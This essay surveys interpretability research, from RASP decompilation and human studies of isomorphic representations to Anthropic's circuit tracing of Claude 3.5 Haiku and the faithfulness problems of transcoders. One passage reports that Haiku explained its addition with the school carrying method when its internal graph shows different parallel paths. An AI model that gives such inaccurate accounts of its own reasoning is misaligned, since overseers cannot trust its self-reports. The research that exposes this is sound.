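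Some researchers had supported the gradient descent account of in-context learning by measuring how similar the effects of the two processes are inside a model. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) challenges this evidence by showing that untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in the prompt, get comparable scores. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps had the same weakness, since they matched an algorithm to networks that had not learned one.

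### Transformers as readable programs

Each equivalent so far took a lot of expert work or suited only one kind of task. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav later took a more general approach by designing RASP, a programming language for describing transformers, whose instructions correspond to what a transformer's parts can do. One instruction selects which positions each position reads from, as attention does, and another combines the values at those positions. To reverse a four-letter word, for instance, a RASP program has position 1 copy the letter at position 4, position 2 copy the letter at position 3, and so on.

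Translating a program into a transformer is easier than the reverse. A compiler can turn a RASP program into weights that carry out its steps, so the match is exact by construction. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compiled transformers often have more layers than they need, and their attention is all or nothing, unlike that of trained models. Researchers have since developed a way to convert them into transformers with more realistic weights, and have published collections of compiled programs, including one of 86 programs and one of 121 written by GPT-4. These collections are useful for testing interpretability methods because the program each transformer implements is known in advance.

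Another option is to restrict training so that the weights always correspond to a valid program. The result is readable, but it is a new model, like Chu and colleagues' constrained networks.

Recovering a program from an ordinary trained transformer is much harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a general method for doing this and applies it to small transformers built like GPT-2, an early language model, and trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. The method often recovers a short program that does what the transformer does.

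The decompiled programs bear on a conjecture that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Earlier theory showed that transformers could carry out such programs, but not that trained ones do so in a form that people can read. The decompiled programs are direct evidence that some do, at least among small models that succeed on longer inputs. Models that fail on longer inputs may have no short program to find, much as the email network had no small automaton.

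## Does a more familiar form help people understand?

The trigonometric account of modular addition is easy to follow only for readers who remember how sines and cosines work. Others may do better with an account that describes the same calculation as a clock hand making one turn for each number.

Erasmus and colleagues say that understanding "is not isomorphism invariant". A property is invariant under isomorphism if, whenever one of two isomorphic structures has it, the other does too, as with the number of parts. Whether a particular person understands a structure is not invariant, because it depends on how the structure is presented and what the person already knows.

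Experiments can test how often a change of form helps and which forms help. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with puzzles. More recently, researchers have tested how well people can use predictive models in different forms.

### Number scrabble

In number scrabble, two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and each digit can be taken only once. The first player to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose Anna has 4 and 6, Ben has 5, and it is Ben's turn. Should he take 2?

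Most people have to work through a lot of sums to answer this. The question is easier with a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Exactly eight sets of three different digits add up to 15, and each is one of the eight lines in the square, so number scrabble is isomorphic to noughts and crosses. Anna has two opposite corners and Ben has the centre. If Ben takes a third corner, Anna takes the fourth, which blocks his diagonal and gives her two open lines at once. In number scrabble, Ben takes 2, Anna takes 8, and she can then win with 1 or 3. Ben should take an odd digit instead.

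*Number scrabble (aka Fifteen)*, a page of teaching notes, reports that Herbert Simon used the game to show how much representation matters. The magic square lets players look for lines instead of adding numbers, and lets them use strategies they learned as children from noughts and crosses. Someone who has never played noughts and crosses gets only the first benefit, and someone who doesn't know the magic square gets neither, even after years of playing noughts and crosses.

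*Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* describes an experiment with three versions of noughts and crosses, in which players tried to get circles in a line, numbers that add up to 15, or circles that share a colour. People with a better version learned faster and found more general forms of the winning strategy. Practice on one version could help or harm performance on another. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, also found that different versions led people to different strategies, and that planning had little effect.

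The strategies can differ because each form makes different facts easy to notice. An even digit belongs to three winning sets and an odd digit other than 5 belongs to two, just as a corner square is on three lines and a side square is on two. This is easy to see on the grid, but few people would notice it from the digits alone.

### Monsters and globes

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in its smallest common version, three discs of different sizes. The player moves one disc at a time from peg to peg and may never put a disc on a smaller one. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon invented versions of it about monsters holding globes. In a Monster Move problem, the monsters pass globes to each other. In a Monster Change problem, they keep their globes but change the globes' sizes. The parts correspond as follows:

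| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| disc | globe | monster |
| peg | monster | size of globe |
| smaller disc | larger globe | larger monster |
| Only the top disc on a peg can move. | If a monster holds two globes, only the larger can move. | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change. |
| A disc cannot go on a smaller disc. | A globe cannot go to a monster with a larger globe. | A globe cannot become the same size as a larger monster's globe. |

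Each position and legal move in one puzzle has a counterpart in the others. If structure alone determined difficulty, the puzzles would be equally hard.

*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) summarizes how long people took to solve different versions of the same puzzle. Hayes and Simon found that Monster Change problems took about twice as long as Monster Move problems. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with discs and pegs.

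The main reason seems to be memory. In one experiment, people saw a position for a moment and judged whether a move was legal. They were faster when the same monster held the two globes they had to compare. When different monsters held the globes, people were slower because they had to keep one globe in mind while looking at the other. Monster Change was harder still, because they had to imagine the globe's new size before comparing it.

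These differences in the time per move were too small to explain a ratio of 16 to 1. The rest of the difference came from planning. At first, people moved slowly and often illegally, and after most of their solution time they were no closer to the goal than when they started. Then they quickly made a series of nearly faultless moves and finished within about a minute. This last phase was almost the same in every version, so the harder forms mainly delayed its start.

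Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model to account for this pattern. Its working memory has about five slots for the current rule, imagined objects and any intermediate goals. At first, the rule about where a globe can go fills four slots in Monster Move and all five in Monster Change, which leaves little or no room to plan. When the model breaks a rule, the rule is presented again, and the model may learn to store it in a single slot. Once it has learned the rules, it can plan two moves ahead, which is enough to solve the puzzle.

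If memory is the obstacle, people should do better when they can see what they would otherwise have to remember. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who moved objects on a screen solved the Monster Change problem in half the time it took people using paper and pencil. The puzzle's form and rules were the same for both groups.

The story of monsters and globes does not help, although its objects are familiar and it is as easy to picture as a stack of discs, because nobody has practice in reasoning about globes that change size under these rules. An explanation of a network in everyday words can have the same fault if the reader has no practice with the reasoning.

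### Does understanding one form carry over to the other?

An interpretation is supposed to help people understand the explanation they started from, so they have to transfer what they learn back to it. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi* (2000) tested this kind of transfer by giving people a Monster Move problem followed by three Change problems. Solving the Monster Move problem did not help them with the first Change problem, but a benefit appeared gradually and was clear by the third. What people could say about the puzzles afterwards had no simple relation to how well they had done.

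People also often fail to notice that a solution they already know would work. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980, participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road, so he divided it among several roads that met at the fortress.

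Only about 10% of people solved the medical problem without the story. Among those who had read the story, about 30% solved it without a hint, and about 75% solved it after a hint that the story might help. Most readers could therefore use the analogy, but few noticed it on their own. Adding a diagram to the story did not help people notice it. In one experiment, 23% of those who saw both solved the problem before any hint, compared with 40% of those who had only the story.

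The army and the rays are analogous, though not strictly isomorphic. Someone who receives an interpretation of a network already knows that it is about the network, so noticing the connection is less of a problem than it was for these participants. But she still needs to know which part of the interpretation corresponds to which part of the network. For example, someone with only the plain-language recipe for |x| can predict every output of the two-unit network, but she can't predict the effect of a broken unit unless she knows which step of the recipe that unit carries out.

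### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

Some changes of form help with almost no training. Suppose 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? The answer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 8%

The same facts can also be stated as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, which is again about 8%. Counts like these, which cover everyone in one group, are called natural frequencies.

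In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this type. Some versions gave the usual information, as above. Others gave only the two quantities needed for the final division, for instance that 103 of 1,000 women test positive and that 8 of the 1,000 test positive and have cancer. The share of correct reasoning was:

| | Usual information | Only the two final quantities |
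|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 16% | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

Natural frequencies shorten the calculation, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is. This explains only part of their advantage. In the right-hand column, both versions need just one division, and the students still did much better with counts.

The effect has held up, though with fewer correct answers. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found that about 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people got the answer wrong.

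The puzzle and probability experiments suggest that a second form helps most when people already know how to reason with it, have less to keep in mind when using it, and know how its parts match the original. But these experiments measured how well people solved problems, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of networks.

### Why linear models and small trees count as interpretable

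Erasmus and colleagues suggest that researchers turn networks into trees because tree-like structures are common in everyday life, and they think this familiarity may make it reasonable to expect trees to be understandable. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks instead at the form of the models and asks what allows a person to grasp the function a model computes. By grasping, he means an ability that other people can check, such as working out how the output changes with an input, or seeing roughly how the function behaves without calculating it.

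A linear model is easy to grasp in this sense partly because, as Páez also noted, a person can consider the effect of each input separately. A given change in an input also has the same effect in every case, so someone who knows how the model responds around one case knows how it responds around any other.

A person can't tell how a decision tree handles one loan applicant from how it handles an applicant on another branch. To understand the whole tree, they have to start at the top and see how the questions divide all the applicants into groups. The tree is readable if there are few groups and a short series of answers describes each one.

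Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability and that no single mathematical property explains both. Small decision trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or even monotone (always rising or always falling). The only functions that are both linear and small decision trees are constants, which give the same output for every input.

Whether a tree or a linear model is easier to understand depends on the function. A score that counts how many of ten symptoms a patient has is a one-line linear model, but a tree needs 1,024 leaves to give the score exactly. A rule that outputs 1 if all ten symptoms are present and 0 otherwise takes ten questions in a tree, but no linear model reproduces it. A researcher who always uses the same form will sometimes make a simple function look complicated.

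Räz also identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. Deep networks do badly on all four. The four don't combine into a single score, though, because a model can do badly on one and still be readable. For example, even a small decision tree can involve interactions among several inputs, but they are easy to follow because each is a series of yes-or-no questions.

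Two of Räz's examples lie between simple models and networks. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the results, so a person can look at the curves one by one. A MARS model (multivariate adaptive regression splines) adds up ReLU functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other, and it can also multiply them together. The two-unit network for |x| is therefore also a MARS model, with two ReLU functions that meet at zero.

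This suggests that networks are hard to understand because their units combine hundreds of inputs and later layers combine the results again, not because the units are ReLUs.

Räz relies on the models' mathematical properties and on textbook assessments, not on tests of readers. If form is what matters, as he argues, a small tree should help anyone who learns to read one, but if familiarity matters more, it should most help people who already think in that way. Räz quotes a textbook's suggestion that trees are popular in medicine "perhaps because" they resemble a doctor's thinking, which is closer to the familiarity account.

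### How well can people use these models?

The layout of information can matter even when the content is the same. In 1988, Ruth Day reported that people who studied medication instructions as a list answered 56% of questions about them correctly, while those who studied the same instructions as a grid answered 78%.

Johan Huysmans and colleagues found a similar advantage for tables in 2011. They asked 51 business students to apply models for credit decisions and answer questions about them. The models took the form of decision tables, trees or rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the decision for each. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most found tables the easiest to use. They did worse with larger models in every form. These results are evidence against treating trees as the natural choice, though people who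 use tables at work may have more practice with them than most.

Isaac Lage and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity make rules harder to use. They used sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Online participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation, and said whether changing an input would affect it. They slowed down most when rules introduced new concepts, which they had to look up or remember while applying other rules. Longer rule sets also slowed them, but repeating the same terms made little difference. The effects on accuracy were less clear.

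This fits the experiments with monsters and globes, in which the number of things to keep in mind predicted difficulty better than the puzzle's structure did. It also suggests a drawback of some isomorphic explanations. Naming each part of a network shortens the explanation, but the reader has to remember what each name stands for.

This study and an earlier one by the same group compared sets of rules only with other sets of rules. They show which rules are easier to use, but not whether rules are easier to use than linear models, trees or networks. Erasmus and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that short rule lists and linear models work well for people, which is a broader claim than the studies support.

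Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of whether seeing inside a model helps, in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its inputs and output. The models made the same predictions in every version, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

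People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, as Räz's account would suggest. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants. Worse, people who could see a model's weights were less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted them.

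The two results are compatible. Seeing a model's weights helps a person predict its output because she has to carry out the model's calculation. But she notices a wrong output by comparing it with what she knows about apartments, and time spent on the weights may interfere with that. A hospital that wants radiologists to catch a network's errors should therefore test whether they catch more errors, since radiologists who can predict the network's outputs may still miss its mistakes.

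### Feeling that one understands

People can also be mistaken about whether they understand a model. Räz notes that grasping something takes more than feeling that you understand it. Huysmans and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence, and tables scored best on both. But confidence need not match accuracy, especially when the explanation describes an opaque model from the outside.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, by asking participants to predict a model's outputs with and without them. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME, for example, helped with tabular data but not with text. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones had helped. A developer who chooses an explanation method by asking users what they like could therefore easily choose one that doesn't help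 them understand the model.

Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed SHAP explanations of individual predictions to people without technical training, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to answer questions about how the model behaved in general. The explanations had led them to think they understood the model better than they did. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it also occurs with everyday things such as zips and locks.

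The studies of model explanations measured different things:

| Study | Ability to predict or apply the model | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Huysmans and colleagues | accuracy and speed of answers | confidence and preferred form |
| Lage and colleagues | accuracy and speed of answers | rated difficulty |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | error in guessing the model's output | following its advice and correcting its mistakes |
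| Hase and Bansal | accuracy in guessing the model's output | ratings of the explanations |
| Chromik and colleagues | questions about the model's general behaviour | rated understanding before and after |

In the first three studies, participants worked with the model itself, so anyone who understood what they saw understood the model. A surrogate only approximates the model, so someone can understand the surrogate and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a patient can predict a distilled tree's diagnosis 95% of the time, and the tree agrees with the forest it approximates 90% of the time. If there are only two possible diagnoses, she will be right about the forest between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on how often her errors fall on cases where the tree and forest disagree. Neither testing her only on the tree nor asking whether she finds it clear would measure how well she predicts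 the forest.

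## How are the two strategies combined to explain language models?

One way to narrow the gap between a surrogate and its model is to approximate only some of the model's components and keep the rest. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic researchers built on this idea and tested mainly on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

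### Features in place of neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most layers have an attention step and a feed-forward block of neurons. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position in the text, which later layers read.

Neurons are poor building blocks for an explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units respond to one recognizable thing each, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. They call these units features. (Elsewhere in machine learning, a feature is an input, such as a patient's age.)

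A sparse autoencoder, the older tool for finding features, breaks down the numbers at one point in the model. It shows what the model represents there, but not how the model calculated it. A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, so it approximates a step of the calculation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

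Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

where E(ℓ) is a table of weights and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The estimate of the block's output adds up contributions from all the features so far:

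ŷ(ℓ) = D(1, ℓ) · a(1) + D(2, ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ, ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here D(k, ℓ) contains the weights with which layer k's features write to layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the block's true output, summed over layers, plus λ times a penalty that grows as more features become active. This is the same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity as in LIME.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

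The replacement model uses the features in place of every feed-forward block. On its own, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The models disagree partly because each layer of the replacement receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the errors build up.

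### Exact outputs for one prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain an arbitrary output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other. They also record the factors the model uses to rescale the residual stream.
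2. They run the features in place of the feed-forward blocks, keeping the recorded attention patterns and factors fixed.
3. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the block's true output and the features' estimate. This difference is the error term.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and its values match at every layer. But the third step would produce this match for any set of features, however bad.

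The network for |x| shows why. The surrogate g(x) = −x is wrong for every positive input. At x = 0.5 it gives −0.5, so adding an error term of 1 makes its output correct. If x then rises to 0.6 and the error term stays at 1, the network's output rises to 0.6 but the corrected surrogate's falls to 0.4, because the error term corrects the output only at x = 0.5 and leaves the surrogate's mechanism unchanged.

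Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it further away. The comparison is slightly generous because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point, whereas the replacement model's error terms guarantee only the right value. The researchers test separately, by experiment, whether the replacement responds correctly to small changes.

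### From features to a graph

Once the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, everything that happens between one feature and the next is linear. The effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is therefore a simple product,

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) combines all the direct routes from s to t. The sum of these effects is the value that t compares with its threshold.

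Researchers draw the effects as arrows in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Error terms have only outgoing arrows, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of different sizes using a completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for:

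| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

People then label each feature by reading texts that activate it, and group features that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and letter cases. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one node. In the simplified graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for writing their initials, and these lead to "DAG".

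The finished explanation combines several relations to the original model:

| Part of the explanation | Relation to the original model on this prompt |
|---|---|
| attention patterns | copied exactly, but not explained |
| features' estimates of the feed-forward outputs | approximation |
| error terms | make the values exact, but have no interpretation |
| arrows between features | claim that the original has matching steps with matching effects |
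| labels and groups | a person's summary of the features |

The arrows are the part that resembles isomorphism, although the standard is closer to causal abstraction because many neurons can correspond to one feature. Readers most want to rely on this part, but good reconstruction does not show that the arrows are correct.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test case because researchers can run a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when it is active. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains several paths that work in parallel:

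- One path handles the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5.
- Other paths handle the approximate size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.

The paths meet near the end of the model. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

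The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized table. A table is necessary because no single feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Before applying its threshold, a feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive too. So a feature that detected all sums equal to 5 in one step would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

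Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. The corresponding change to the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. They warn against reading too much into such numbers.

The school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1 would also give 98, because 39 + 59 = 98. The better evidence for separate paths is that reversing the features for the last digit left the features for approximate size mostly unchanged, including the one for a sum near 92. If the tens digit had depended on a carried 1, reversing the last-digit features should have changed it too.

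Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 + 9" feature active outside arithmetic problems, when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. This supports the label more strongly than the original sum does, because the new last digit matched the label even though the citation has no plus sign.

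Kantamneni and Tegmark had described language models as adding with periodic features and a version of the Clock algorithm, which small transformers use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own account largely compatible with this. They accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some of the less important ones could be by-products of the periodic representation.

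When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same parallel paths as before and no sign of the school method. Haiku learned to write explanations from texts in which people explain their arithmetic, and it learned to add separately. Its explanation gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the one Haiku used, which is the problem raised in the rationalization objection.

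### How much do the interventions confirm?

Some interventions swap features between prompts, much like interchange interventions. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this change on its own, though the graph also shows a direct link between the two that works alongside the route through Texas.

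Ameisen and colleagues tested the method more broadly on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features influence which others.

They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared how each responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At 0.8, even the best rescaling of one response misses 36% of the other's squared size. The responses differed considerably more over the following layers, especially in size.

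Larger transcoders reconstructed the original model's values better, but their responses to changes matched the model's slightly less well. Even with millions of features, better reconstruction did not bring a closer match in mechanism.

The interventions also have limits. Researchers apply each change over a range of layers and hold the feed-forward outputs in that range at precalculated values. A direct arrow from one feature to another is then almost certain to pass the test. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, reversing A will reduce B almost automatically, so only the effect on C tests the graph. Researchers also tend to choose the range that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push features far beyond zero to change an answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. To reduce hindsight bias, they settled the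 labels and groups before measuring the effects.

The published cases were also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs covered only a small part of what the model did.

### Features that reproduce the output by another route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model lacks. In its example, the original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU units per number. A transcoder trained on random lists recovers these units almost exactly.

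Olah then repeated one list in the training data, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder normally needs three active features to reproduce p, one for each 1. A single feature that detects p and outputs p gives the same result with a lower sparsity penalty, because fewer features are active. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned such a "datapoint feature", although the original has no unit that detects p.

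Suppose the feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs if it is positive. For p, the result is 3 − 2 = 1, so every output is right. If the first number falls to 0.5, the original's outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, but the datapoint feature gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for all three. Someone who read the transcoder would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs, when in the original each depends on only one.

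Whether a transcoder forms datapoint features depends on how often its training data repeat and how strong the sparsity penalty is. Text from the internet repeats many passages, such as software licences. A datapoint feature for such a passage may still be right, because the language model may have memorized the passage too. The transcoder's reconstruction error does not show whether the model has done so.

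As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. In the example, this removed the datapoint feature, though some other features remained slightly off. He does not expect or want a perfect match in language models, because spreading concepts over many neurons blurs the Jacobian. He presents the note as preliminary.

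Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers built a network that calculates in two steps whether a differs from b and c differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one unit, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly, like a lookup table.

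Deleting a step shows how the transcoder differs from the original. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, e, g and the output all equal 1. If someone sets e to 0, the original's output falls to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the transcoder's output stays at 1 because it does not depend on e. The transcoder has the right value at every layer, but changing those values can have the wrong effect on its output. By itself, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of explanatory faithfulness would still give it a perfect score, because the measure compares values layer by layer.

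The training objective favors this shortcut because writing to extra layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the combined length of a feature's output weights. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of 16 layers has a combined length of √16 = 4, while 16 separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 16.

Results from real language models are consistent with this account. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Google's Gemma 2, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers. This evidence is weaker than that from the toy network, because even a faithful cross-layer transcoder would shift influence towards early layers. Models often repeat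 and amplify the same information over many layers, and the transcoder is meant to merge these repetitions into one early feature.

Ameisen and colleagues had already found a case where merging hid an interaction between features. On a prompt about capitals, transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other in turn. The cross-layer version shortened the paths and made the graph easier to read, but the graph no longer showed this interaction.

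One commenter on the work on unfaithful circuits argued that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two programs can multiply numbers in different ways and still produce the same output for every input. The commenter's standard is enough for predicting outputs, but not for deciding which part of a model to change.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends one alternative, skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from a block's input to its output and give a better trade-off between readability and performance. *Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders* describes features that each depend on only a few earlier ones, which should make the graph simpler with less pruning. The first results were moderately encouraging, but neither change directly rewards a transcoder for having the same steps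 as the original. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source library for making and testing these graphs, which has made it easier for outsiders to check such claims.

### Attention, missing features and labels

Fixing the attention patterns makes the graph linear, but the graph then omits why the model attends to some words and not others, which is part of what people want explained. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" the first time. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the options, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and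 colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

Error terms can also hide the important step. The researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although the output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about a famous person, researchers need to know that the features for being unable to answer would otherwise have been active. They can add inactive features to the graph by hand, but only if they already suspect that those features matter.

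Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled the addition features using only examples of text. For instance, they thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. They could correct such mistakes by checking all 10,000 sums, but there is no complete list of inputs to check for features about harmful requests or unfamiliar names. They generally found human-written labels more reliable than automatic ones.

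The features may also be too specific for the labels readers want to give them. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A node labelled "say 'during'" is therefore usually a group of features that someone put together for one prompt, and the group for the next prompt may contain different features. How finely the features divide up the model's behaviour depends on the size of the transcoder as well as on the model.

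### When is a shorter explanation better?

Pruning, sparsity and grouping all make the explanation shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a link between brevity and understanding, drawing on work by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this view, someone understands a set of observations if she has an explanation that compresses them and lets her reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions.

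Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They count only compressions that help people understand. This condition alone does not exclude short, clear explanations of the wrong thing, such as the school method of addition. The method replaces a list of 10,000 answers with a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and most people find it easy to follow. It compresses Haiku's correct answers very well but does not describe how Haiku calculates them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude it by separately requiring an explanation to match the model's internal steps.

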